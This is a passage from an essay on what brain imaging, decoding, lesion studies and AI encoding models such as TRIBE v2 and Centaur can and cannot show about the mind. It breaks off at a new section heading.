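If a region's activity rises with the strength of a memory, it should be lowest for new words, higher for "know" and highest for "remember". A region that is most active for "know" fits neither this order nor its reverse. A defender of the single-process theory could reply that the region responds to uncertainty, which is greatest for memories of middling strength. Henson's argument also assumes that neural activity affects the blood signal in the same way in both regions, and the results of Epp and colleagues give some reason to doubt that.

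*Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* notes two further limits. The method favours the theory with more processes, because almost any difference in brain activity supports it, while the simpler theory has to rely on finding no difference. Both theories may also be wrong.

*What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* raises a more basic objection, that many psychological theories make no predictions about the brain. This is correct, and scans can't test those theories. The paper also argues that knowing where a process happens would tell us little about how it happens. But Henson's test depends only on whether two judgments produce patterns of activity that a single process could not, wherever that activity is. The method is useful when psychologists commit to such a prediction in advance.

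### What a classifier can read

Decoding seems to improve on reverse inference because it uses the pattern across many voxels instead of the activity of one area. A classifier learns from labelled scans, such as those of people looking at faces or houses, then labels new ones. If it succeeds, the scans must contain information that distinguishes faces from houses.

When a classifier can decode information from activity in a brain region, many researchers conclude that the region represents that information. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2019) calls this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false. The retina is a counterexample. Everything people see about a face passes through it, so a good enough classifier could tell faces from houses by the activity of retinal cells, but nobody thinks the retina recognises faces. Successful decoding shows that a classifier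 can extract the information from a region, not that later parts of the brain extract it from there and use it.

Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *Ghosts in machine learning for cognitive neuroscience*, list this problem alongside the difficulty of finding out what information the classifier itself uses. Its weights can be misleading, as Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014. Suppose voxel A carries a signal that is 1 for faces and 0 for houses, plus noise, and voxel B carries only the same noise. If the noise is 3 while someone looks at a face, A reads 4 and B reads 3. A classifier can recover the signal perfectly by subtracting B from A, so B gets a negative weight as large as A's positive one, even though B contains no information about faces. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* similarly notes that decoding accuracy tests whether a model works as a whole but not which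 variables contribute.

The classifier may also rely on a difference the researcher didn't intend to measure. If people find one of two tasks harder, a classifier can tell the tasks apart by the effort they take. This can happen even when the tasks are equally difficult on average across the group, because one person may find the first task harder and another the second, and a classifier trained separately on each person can still use that difference.

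Decoding also faces Poldrack's problem with selectivity. A classifier trained only on reward and its absence must choose one of the two, even when it is given a scan of someone who is merely surprised. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* says that researchers usually achieve high accuracy by restricting the context, with little evidence that the patterns carry over to new laboratories, designs and groups of people. Weiskopf (2021), in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, argues more generally that decoding gives no new answer to the old worries about reverse inference.

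One remedy is to train classifiers on many studies at once. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes how this accounts for areas that are active in many tasks, so that activity in them no longer counts as good evidence for any one task. This should estimate selectivity better than a single experiment can, but it doesn't show that the brain uses the information the classifier relies on.

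Linking a decoded pattern to behaviour gives better evidence that the brain uses the information than decoding alone. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) had people judge the shapes of briefly presented objects, and could decode the shape's category both from early visual areas and from a later area that responds to objects. When people answered incorrectly, the pattern was less distinct in the later area but not in the early ones. This suggests that the later area's activity matters for the judgment, though a lapse of attention might have weakened both the pattern and the performance.

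### What lesions and stimulation add

An experimenter can test whether the brain uses some activity by changing that activity and seeing whether behaviour changes. Katz and colleagues (2016) trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. The activity of neurons in a parietal area called LIP strongly predicted the monkeys' decisions. But when the researchers silenced LIP with a drug, the monkeys' judgments were about as good as before. Silencing MT, a visual area that responds to motion, made them much worse. A researcher who relied on decoding alone might well have concluded that the decision was made in LIP.

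A lack of effect is hard to interpret, however, because other areas may take over. In 2022 Jeurissen and colleagues reported that silencing LIP affects such decisions at first, but that the monkeys compensate, partly within a single session. The earlier result therefore shows that monkeys can make these decisions without LIP, but LIP may still play a part normally.

In people, researchers can briefly disrupt a brain area with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies a magnetic pulse from outside the skull. Pitcher and colleagues (2009) used it on three neighbouring visual areas that functional MRI had identified as responding mainly to faces, bodies and objects respectively. Disrupting each area impaired judgments about its own category and left judgments about the other two largely intact. This is much stronger evidence than the scans alone because it rules out the possibility that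 the face area merely receives a copy of information that the brain uses elsewhere. The other two areas serve as controls for general effects such as distraction.

Lesion and stimulation studies have weaknesses too. A stroke can cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area, and stimulation spreads along connections to distant regions. An area may also be necessary for a process without performing it, just as a radio needs its power supply to play music. Interventions show that an area affects a process, but researchers still need recordings and a theory to say what the area contributes.

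### Activity that isn't there

All of these inferences assume that the measured activity is real. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They then used a standard analysis to test each of 8,064 voxels separately, with a threshold that a voxel with no response would pass one time in a thousand. Sixteen voxels passed, some of them clustered in the fish's brain cavity.

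Chance alone would produce about eight significant voxels (8,064 × 0.001), and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels passed. These corrections were already well known, so the demonstration doesn't discredit functional MRI, but Bennett and colleagues found that between 25 and 40 per cent of the imaging papers in several journals in 2008 had not used them.

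Corrections for multiple comparisons can also fail. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) took resting scans from 499 healthy people and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, so any task-related activity they found was a false positive. Popular methods for detecting clusters, which should have given a false positive in 5 per cent of analyses, gave one in up to 70 per cent. The methods assumed a pattern of noise that real scans don't have. Corrections applied voxel by voxel gave far fewer false positives.

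Another error is to select voxels for their high correlations and then report the correlation in those same voxels, which exaggerates effects. Vul and colleagues (2009), in a paper first called *Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience*, noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. These figures are suspiciously high because two noisy measures can't usually correlate more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With plausible reliabilities of 0.7 for the scans and 0.8 for the questionnaires, this limit is about 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had calculated the correlations in 55 papers, and more than half had selected the voxels with the highest correlations and reported the average across them.

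In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.68 to pass a significance threshold of 0.001. If the true correlation is 0.3 in every voxel, only voxels where noise has pushed it above 0.68 will pass, so any correlation the study reports will be at least 0.68. Researchers can avoid this inflation by selecting voxels with one set of data and measuring the correlation in another, as modellers do with held-out data.

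Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied that selecting the voxels was a proper statistical test, so the correlations might be too large but needn't be false. They are right if the threshold properly corrects for the number of voxels. But their argument doesn't make the reported sizes accurate, and those sizes matter to anyone who wants to know how much of a person's character a scan can predict.

### Differences between people

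Marek and colleagues (2022) showed how small these correlations usually are. They combined data on about 50,000 people from three large projects and related differences in brain structure and connectivity to differences in traits such as intelligence and mental health, an approach they called "brain-wide association studies". In their most carefully cleaned data, the median absolute correlation was 0.01, the top 1 per cent were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16, which corresponds to 2.6 per cent of the variance.

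The typical imaging study had about 25 people. With so few, chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.2, so two studies can easily find strong effects in opposite directions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 in a single test, a study needs roughly 2,200 people, and more if it tests many regions. When studies are too small, journals that mostly publish significant results will mostly publish exaggerated ones, through the same selection that inflated the voodoo correlations.

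These numbers don't apply to most of the experiments in this section. Henson asked whether brain activity differs between two judgments by the same people, and Pitcher tested the effect of disturbing a brain area. Such effects can be large in nearly everyone, so a few dozen volunteers may be enough.

Two replies weaken the demand for thousands of people in every association study. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) reported that, for some traits, results from models that combine many brain features and are tested on held-out people can replicate with a few hundred participants or fewer. Ooi and colleagues (2025) found that longer scans can partly substitute for more people, and that scans of about 30 minutes are the most cost-effective. But a result can replicate reliably and still account for only a few per cent of the differences between people. Larger samples also do not remove confounders.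 For example, people who fidget in the scanner differ in other ways from people who lie still, and movement alters the signal.

### Brain signatures in the clinic

The best case for prediction comes from signatures, fixed patterns of weights that researchers build in one group of people and test in others. Wager and colleagues (2013) built one for pain caused by heat. In new people, it correctly identified 93 per cent of the cases of painful heat (its sensitivity) and 93 per cent of the cases of harmless warmth (its specificity). The strong painkiller remifentanil reduced the signature's response.

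In Poldrack's terms, the signature is about 13 times as likely to respond to pain as to warmth (0.93/0.07), compared with a ratio of 2.3 for Broca's area and language. A ratio of 13 would raise a prior probability of pain from 0.5 to 0.93, but from 0.05 to only about 0.41. The ratio also depends on what pain is compared with. When Wager and colleagues compared physical pain with the distress of looking at a picture of a former partner after a break-up, sensitivity was 85 per cent and specificity 73 per cent, a ratio of only about 3. The signature did much better at identifying which of two scans from the same person showed physical pain.

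The signature also tracks changes in one person's pain better than it tracks differences in pain between people, and doctors and courts often want to know about those differences. In 2017 a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain advised against using brain imaging to decide whether someone's chronic pain is real. For now the signature is more useful for testing whether a treatment acts on pain processing.

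Scans have had a more direct use with patients who seem unconscious after a brain injury. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked such a patient to imagine playing tennis, and activity appeared in an area involved in planning movement, as it does in healthy people. Concluding that she was following the instruction is a reverse inference, but a strong one, because the researchers chose when to give the instruction. The activity lasted about 30 seconds, until they told her to rest, so it is unlikely to have been an automatic reaction to the word "tennis".

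Bodien and colleagues (2024) used similar tests, with functional MRI or electrodes on the scalp, on 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands. The tests detected a response in the brain activity of 60 of them (25 per cent). Among 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, the tests detected a response in only 38 per cent. A positive result is good evidence that a patient is aware and can follow instructions, but the tests missed most of the patients known to follow commands, so a negative result is very weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

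## Whether a model that predicts brain or behaviour explains it

An encoding model's brain score, like a classifier's accuracy, can be high for reasons that have little to do with how the brain works. Some of these reasons come from how researchers calculate the score.

### What goes into a brain score

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes how the Brain-Score platform scores models of vision. Experimenters showed monkeys 2,560 images for a tenth of a second each, every one a single object on a natural background. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects, and from 88 sites in an earlier area called V4. Scoring a network against such recordings goes roughly as follows:

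1. Give the network the same images and note the activity of every unit in one of its layers.
2. Using some of the images, fit a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the response at one recording site.
3. Use these weights to predict the site's responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. Repeat this for every site and take the median correlation.

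Most researchers also correct for noise. A neuron responds slightly differently each time the same image is shown, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers can measure the reliability of a neuron's responses by showing some images many times and calculating how well the responses agree. If the reliability is 0.64, a perfect model would reach a correlation of about √0.64 = 0.8, the "noise ceiling". A network that reaches 0.6 then has a corrected correlation of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so it predicts 0.75², or about 56 per cent, of the variance that a perfect model could predict.

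The correction can change how scores compare. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), the median ceilings were 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for another, so a raw correlation of 0.5 would become 0.70 for the first monkey and 0.60 for the second. The researchers also dropped 278 of 576 recording sites because their responses were too inconsistent. Scores of this kind therefore describe only the neurons that respond reliably.

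The weights in step 2 matter as much as the network. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* calls them a separate "mapping model", which researchers need because a network's raw output has no particular biological meaning. The units in a layer of thousands can be combined into a huge number of weighted sums, and one of these may match a neuron even if no single unit behaves like it. Testing on held-out images detects weights that have only memorised the training examples, but not features that vary along with the right ones, such as the word lengths that let Toneva's text models predict a region that tracks speech sounds.

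### High scores without a shared mechanism

Macaques have no language, yet language models can predict activity in their visual cortex. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared models' predictions of brain responses in four people and six macaques who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. The language models received only captions, and the researchers averaged each model's internal features over five captions per photograph. These features accurately predicted responses in the later visual areas of both species.

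This is probably because the captions and the brain responses have a common cause, the contents of the photograph. If the photograph shows a dog on a beach, people write "dog" and "beach", and neurons that respond to animals or open scenes become active. Conwell et al. conclude that language reflects the statistical structure of the visual world, and that how well a language model predicts responses in human visual cortex may have nothing to do with people having learned language.

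A network can also predict a brain area without using the parts that look like the area's counterparts. Human visual cortex has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and some units in artificial networks respond mainly to the same categories. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, researchers removed all such units and refitted the encoding models, then fitted models using only those units. The units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain regions. Someone who requires a model's variables to correspond to parts of the mechanism would count this against the network, because its predictions did not depend on the obvious correspondence.

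Researchers have disagreed more sharply about models of language. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly all the explainable variance in one set of functional MRI responses to sentences. Even untrained models with random weights did surprisingly well, which suggested that the architecture itself made them brain-like.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets behind these claims, concentrating on one in which people read short passages. Earlier researchers had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into fitting and testing sets. But the functional MRI signal drifts slowly, so each response resembles the ones just before and after it. Suppose three successive sentences give responses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and only the middle one is in the testing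 set. Averaging its neighbours predicts it exactly, without any information about what the sentences mean. On shuffled data, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the responses better than the language models did.

When Feghhi and colleagues stopped neighbouring sentences from leaking into the test, the untrained models predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage did. Most of the trained models' score came from these two features plus a fixed list of numbers for each word's meaning. Context, which modern language models use and these fixed lists ignore, added only a little. In a 2025 follow-up, the group reported that word position and word rate (how many words people read or hear in a given time) were competitive with trained language models across these datasets.

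*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) defends the correlations between models and brains. It reports that they are specific to models trained on human language, which sentence length and position alone would not explain. It also reports that they depend on positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer the order of the words. One would expect this second result if position accounted for much of the correlations.

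Feghhi's analysis covers a few datasets, and a small contribution from context remained, so it doesn't show that language models and brains have nothing in common. But *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) identifies a further difficulty. Neuroscientists already knew the rough order of processing stages in vision and could check whether a network's layers followed it. They know much less about the stages of language processing, so they have no agreed standard for telling a real correspondence from a superficial one.

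### Cao and Yamins on why such networks explain

In two papers titled *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2024), the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins make the most developed case that some of these networks explain what they predict. Their first argument is about what counts as describing a mechanism. They accept the mechanists' demand that a model's parts and activities correspond to the brain's, but ask how exact the correspondence has to be.

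No two monkeys have the same neurons, so if an explanatory model had to match a brain cell by cell, one monkey's visual cortex would not be a good model of another's, although everyone agrees that the two work in the same way. Cao and Yamins therefore propose two conditions. The model must be abstract but still "runnable", meaning that it takes in actual images and produces both internal responses and behaviour. The rules for mapping the model to a brain must also be the same as those for mapping one brain to another. Cao and Yamins call this standard 3M++, after the older "model-to-mechanism mapping" test.

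*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) turns the second condition into a procedure. Matching each unit to one neuron is too strict, since it fails even between animals, while a very flexible mapping lets almost anything match. The paper therefore finds the strictest kind of mapping that still works between animals, then applies it between model and animal in both directions. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) similarly requires that a model's internal activity differ from a brain's by no more than individual brains differ from one another.

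This is a good answer to the complaint that artificial networks leave out channels, transmitters and cell types, since a model can legitimately omit such details if they also vary between brains that work alike. It is a weaker answer to the problem of confounders. Sentence position would also help to predict one person's brain activity from another's, so passing the test on poorly designed stimuli would prove little.

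Cao and Yamins's second argument is that a network's training task can explain why the brain is the way it is. A network's internal features result from training rather than from an engineer's design. If a network trained to recognise objects develops features like those in IT, the task explains why IT has such features, much as the demands of flight explain why birds and aeroplanes both have wings. Yamins and colleagues had found in 2014 that networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better, although they had not trained the networks on neural data.

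The argument works only if there is reason to think that different systems will solve a task in the same way. Cao and Yamins offer the "contravariance principle", which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can perform it. For example, far fewer devices can recognise a half-hidden dog from any angle and in any light than can tell a black square from a white one.

By training networks, researchers can also run experiments that they couldn't run on people. Most people find upside-down faces unusually hard to recognise compared with other upside-down objects. Katharina Dobs and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on different tasks, and found that those trained to identify faces had the same difficulty, while those trained only to classify objects did not. This comparison meets Woodward's requirement that an explanation show what would have been different under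 other conditions. It explains why a system that learns to identify faces would have this weakness, but it doesn't establish that the brain's circuits produce the weakness in the same way as the network's.

Results from later networks count against the contravariance principle. As networks became more accurate at labelling photographs, their fit to IT stopped improving and in some comparisons got worse. Networks that learn from unlabelled images can also predict IT about as well as those trained to name objects, so we can't tell from a brain score which task shaped the brain. Defenders can reply that primates didn't evolve to label photographs from the internet, and that networks trained on a more natural task would match the brain more closely again. That may be true, but the brain's task would have to be identified independently, because a task we call natural only because the resulting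 network scores well can't explain the score.

### Predicting the network from the brain

If a network and a brain work the same way, each should predict the other. Kohitij Kar and Sabine Muzellec's group at York University in Canada tested this, as described earlier, and found that networks predicted neurons fairly well but neurons predicted many of the networks' features poorly.

*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), an independent paper, describes how to compute both scores. Forward predictivity is the usual brain score. For reverse predictivity, researchers fit weights on the neurons to predict each unit of the network, with the same held-out testing and noise correction, then average over units.

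An invented example shows how prediction and explanation can differ. Suppose a network has three units that measure independent features a, b and c of an image, and a monkey has two neurons that respond to a + b and a − b.

| Direction | Targets | Variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Network to brain | a + b and a − b | 100% |
| Brain to network | a, b and c | 100%, 100% and 0%, or 67% on average |

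Halving the sum of the neurons' responses gives a, and halving their difference gives b, but the responses contain no information about c. The ordinary brain score is perfect even though c, a third of the network, has no counterpart in the brain.

According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the asymmetry disappeared when the researchers compared one monkey's neurons with another's. This partly answers the worry that the missing features were in neurons nobody recorded. If a small sample were the whole problem, one monkey's sample should have predicted the other's badly too. But electrodes in the same part of both brains may miss the same features.

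Kar concludes that networks with this asymmetry are not good hypotheses about the brain. This seems right for the network as a whole. But in the example, a researcher could delete c and keep an accurate model of both neurons, so the result may show only that the networks contain too much. The York group found that the parts of a network that align with the brain also predict human behaviour better than the rest, which suggests that part of each network is worth keeping. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Kar's by comparing how each brain region relates to the others. Brains share this pattern of relations with one another, but current models fail to reproduce it.

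### TRIBE v2

Meta's TRIBE v2, the large encoding model, uses three existing AI models to turn video, sound and text into features, which a transformer combines to predict functional MRI responses across the brain. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* reports training it on 25 people, most of them scanned for many hours, and testing it on 695 others.

The test on new people compared the model's predictions with each group's average response. In the dataset with the clearest signal, the correlation was about 0.4, twice the correlation between a typical individual's scan and the group average. But a model can beat an individual scan without resembling a brain more closely than another brain does, because one person's scan is noisy and averaging over many people removes most of the noise. A correlation of 0.4 also corresponds to only 16 per cent of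 the variance.

Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity" and says it lets researchers test theories without human subjects, which is the claim that matters most for explanation. Meta's team gave the model images of faces, places, bodies and written characters, as in a standard imaging experiment. The contrasts between its predictions identified the regions known to respond to each category. The model also predicted more activity in the left hemisphere for sentences than for lists of words.

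Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested TRIBE v2 on two well-established facts about vision. Each half of the visual field activates the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain, and neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring points in view. Strawa showed the model flickering patterns on one side of the screen and rotating wedges, and found no sign of either effect. This may be because the model, according to the TRIBE v2 paper, averages its video features over the whole picture before predicting anything, so a pattern on the left produces much the same numbers as the same pattern on the right.

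The result for sound was more surprising. In human auditory cortex, preferred frequency changes gradually from place to place. In TRIBE v2, the middle half of the preferred frequencies covered only 0.14 octaves, and there was no gradient. The same analysis recovered a spread of two octaves from an artificial model in which Strawa had planted a map, so the method could detect a map if there was one. TRIBE v2 doesn't average its audio features in the same way, and Strawa could not determine why the map was missing.

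The model clearly succeeded on motion. Of the 1 per cent of cortical points that responded most selectively to moving dots, 22 per cent were in MT+, a motion area that takes up only 0.42 per cent of the cortex. That share fell to 10.7 per cent when Strawa removed the soundtrack, even though it was silent. His audit is a single-author preprint, and he did not alter the model to test his explanation, but the left-right difference was still missing in all his controls.

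*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) compared TRIBE v2's predictions with the results of an experiment on people reading charts. In the experiment, bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts produced different levels of activity at 14 places in the cortex. The model correctly predicted which chart produced more activity at 11 of them. Always picking the surface chart would have been right at 8, and several of the model's predicted differences were close to zero. The people in the scanner were also answering questions about the charts, while the model had no task. Meta acknowledges in its paper that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer.

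Despite these failures, a researcher who wants to choose promising pictures of faces for an expensive scan can reasonably try them on TRIBE v2 first, but one who wants to know how the brain keeps track of where a face is would learn nothing from it. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) adds that such models do not explain how receptors, anatomical connections or the balance of excitation and inhibition generate the activity they predict, and recommends using them alongside models that do.

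### Centaur

Centaur predicts human choices instead of brain activity. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Each transcript describes the task and then lists the participant's choices and their outcomes, and Centaur predicts the next choice.

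Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama did, and better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Its internal activity predicted human brain scans better after this training, although the training included no scans. Binz and colleagues present it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition.

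Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied that Centaur lacks the limits that shape human cognition. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could recall 256. When asked to respond as fast as possible, it gave reaction times of around a millisecond, which is too fast for any nervous system. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of the task with an instruction always to answer with the letter J. A system that understood the instruction would have answered J every time, but Centaur often kept predicting the original participants' choices, and on some tasks it still did so better than the specialised models.

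It could do this because the transcript still contained the participant's earlier choices. Suppose people in an experiment repeat their last choice 80 per cent of the time. A program that always predicts a repeat will be right 80 per cent of the time without using any information about the task. This is also why critics want to see how Centaur behaves when it generates a whole session of choices itself. The repeating program would make the same choice every time, which no participant does. Namazova and colleagues (2025) ran Centaur in this way and found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's, despite its accuracy in predicting one choice at a time.

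Earlier choices contain evidence of a person's strategy, so using them is legitimate. But Liu and Ding's result means high accuracy alone can't show that Centaur represents the task as people do.

Binz and colleagues also propose a use for Centaur that avoids this problem. In one experiment, people chose between two products using expert ratings. The researchers had another language model suggest a strategy that people might be following, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy did not. These choices probably followed a pattern that the strategy had missed, rather than being random. The researchers then revised the strategy to cover them, which produced a short rule that anyone can read and that predicted about as well as Centaur.

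The researchers used Centaur to find where their explanation of the choices between products was incomplete, although Centaur did not itself explain those choices. This counts against the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim, in IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, that "by construction" large generative models cannot advance our understanding of the brain, a view close to the impossibility claim. The rule still needs an independent test, such as changing the ratings so that it and rival rules predict different choices.

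### From successful prediction to the best explanation

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers commit a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent, when they conclude that a model works like the brain because it predicts the brain's responses. The conclusion doesn't follow even if a model that works like the brain would predict those responses. Similarly, activity in the striatum doesn't prove that someone feels reward.

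The valid inference is from a model's failure to a difference between the model and the brain. If a model that worked like visual cortex would distinguish left from right, and TRIBE v2 doesn't, then TRIBE v2 doesn't work like visual cortex. A failure can also suggest what a model lacks. Kar et al. (2019) found that networks predicted about 50 per cent of the variance in the earliest part of IT's response to an image, but less than 20 per cent of the variance 150 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The networks passed activity in only one direction, so their failure at later times, together with the extra time that IT needed for difficult images, suggested that the brain was using feedback connections.

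Most scientists would reply that science rarely offers proof. Darwin argued that natural selection explained the evidence better than the alternatives did, and neuroscientists may argue in the same way that a shared mechanism is the best explanation of a high brain score. This kind of argument isn't deductive, so Guest and Martin's point doesn't refute it, but their point does mean that the argument's strength depends on how well it compares the shared mechanism with other explanations.

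A high brain score is stronger evidence that a network works like the inferior temporal cortex if fewer networks that work differently would also get one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 candidate networks work like this area in the respects that interest us, and that 90 per cent of these 20 and 60 per cent of the other 80 would get a high score. Then 18 brain-like networks and 48 others score highly, so the chance that a high scorer is brain-like is 18/66, or 27 per cent. If 90 per cent of the brain-like networks but only 10 per cent of the others passed a better test, 18 brain-like networks and 8 others would pass, and the chance would rise to 18/26, or 69 per cent.

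Researchers can compare only the explanations that someone has thought of. A shared way of processing language looked like a good explanation of how well language models predict brain activity until Feghhi and colleagues tested sentence position as an alternative. The same problem arose with networks that predicted orbits, some of which represented the force of gravity and some of which didn't, but there the researchers knew which alternatives to look for.

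Some newer tests are harder to pass for the wrong reasons. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* tested how well 38 networks predict neurons' responses to kinds of image that were not used to fit the weights. A network's skill at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of image was a poor guide to how well it predicted neurons' responses to those images.

Control is a still more demanding test. The experimenter uses the network to design an image that should push a neuron to a chosen level of activity, then shows the image to the animal. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) succeeded at this with neurons in V4, driving some of them above the levels that natural images produced. This is evidence that the network had captured something about what makes the neurons respond, which a correlation in a fixed set of photographs cannot show. But *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between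 Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks that accurately predict responses to natural images vary widely in how well they can control the same neurons.

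## Whether understanding requires a model that people can grasp

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a neural network to design images that drove neurons in V4, and suggested that scientists could measure their understanding of the brain by how well they can control it. By that measure, a researcher could understand a neuron without any idea of how it works, as long as her network produced images that controlled it. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2020) objects that this only redefines "understanding".

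Someone understands a model if she knows how its predictions arise and can tell roughly what it will predict in a new case. She understands the world through a model if it helps her answer questions about what it models. She may also feel that she understands when she doesn't. A medieval astronomer could understand Ptolemy's epicycles perfectly and feel that he understood Mars, yet be wrong about why Mars seems to move backwards.

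The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out how the devices work. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain them. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that adding irrelevant facts about the brain to bad explanations of psychological findings made the explanations more satisfying to non-experts and students, but not to neuroscientists.

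Understanding also differs from explanation, because an explanation can exist in a book nobody has read, while understanding requires someone to grasp it. A trained network might therefore contain an explanation that nobody understands.

### Chirimuuta's trade-off

Chirimuuta's first case is decoding movements from the motor cortex. For decades researchers relied on the population vector algorithm, which Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced in 1986. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, and that its firing rate varies with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one. The algorithm adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by how fast its neuron fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at 10 units above baseline, one that prefers "left" fires at 4 above, and the rest stay at baseline, the predicted movement is 22 degrees to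 the left of straight down. A person can see without calculating that faster firing from the "left" neuron would turn the movement further left.

The algorithm assumes that the cosine rule holds and that preferred directions are evenly spread, and both assumptions are false. Suppose three neurons prefer "right" and one prefers "up". If someone intends to move diagonally up and to the right, all four fire equally, and the algorithm predicts a movement 18 degrees above the horizontal instead of 45. This bias does little harm in live use, presumably because the user sees the cursor drifting and corrects it.

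Later decoders added a Kalman filter, which keeps the linear relation between firing and movement but makes the cursor less jittery by combining that relation with a running estimate of where the movement is heading. Krishna Shenoy's group then trained a recurrent network, which has feedback loops, to turn neural activity into movement with no assumptions about what the neurons represent. The network got the cursor to its targets faster than a Kalman filter did, but its builders couldn't say how the movement would change if a particular neuron fired faster.

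Models of vision have a similar history. Early models of cells in the retina and primary visual cortex add up the light in one part of a cell's field of view, subtract the light in another part, and convert the result into a firing rate. They predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail on natural images. The normalisation model adds inhibition from neighbouring neurons. In a simplified version, a cell's response is its own input divided by one plus its neighbours' input. A cell with an input of 6 then responds at 2 if its neighbours' input is 2, and at 1 if it is 5.

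This model also predicts responses to natural images poorly. In 2016 McIntosh and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the type used in much of modern image recognition, on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images, and it predicted responses to new images well. Even a network trained only on random flickering noise predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which the older models could not do.

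Chirimuuta's argument from these cases has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. (She takes this criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who found it in the physicists Heisenberg and Feynman.)
2. A model gives scientists understanding of a system only if it is intelligible to them.
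3. Neurons in natural conditions compute complicated nonlinear functions, so only a complicated model can predict their responses accurately.
4. Such a model is less intelligible than a simple one.
5. So gains in predictive accuracy come at the cost of understanding.

To support the second premise, she argues that an opaque network lets us predict what will happen but not understand why. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so a retinal cell that signals the difference between them avoids sending the same information twice. Someone who knows that the cell subtracts can see why subtraction makes sense. A network may have learned the same function, but if people can't work out what that function is, they can't ask why the cell computes it rather than another.

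For the fourth premise, Chirimuuta lists four features that make the older models intelligible. They are mostly linear, they include a theory of what the neurons do, and researchers can draw them as circuits and write down the function they compute. She argues that a trained network's function, even written out in full, would have too many terms for a scientist to get a feel for its behaviour, so she expects the trade-off to be permanent. Her claim covers only models of the functions that neurons compute, but she expects similar trade-offs wherever scientists need accurate predictions of complicated systems outside the laboratory.

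The fourth premise is less secure than it looks. In 2019 Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues reduced a network like the one McIntosh trained to several small circuits. Each circuit accounts for one known response of the retina, such as the burst that some cells give when a regular series of flashes stops. The whole network remained complicated, but the researchers could understand the part that answered their question.

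### Whether understanding has to be true

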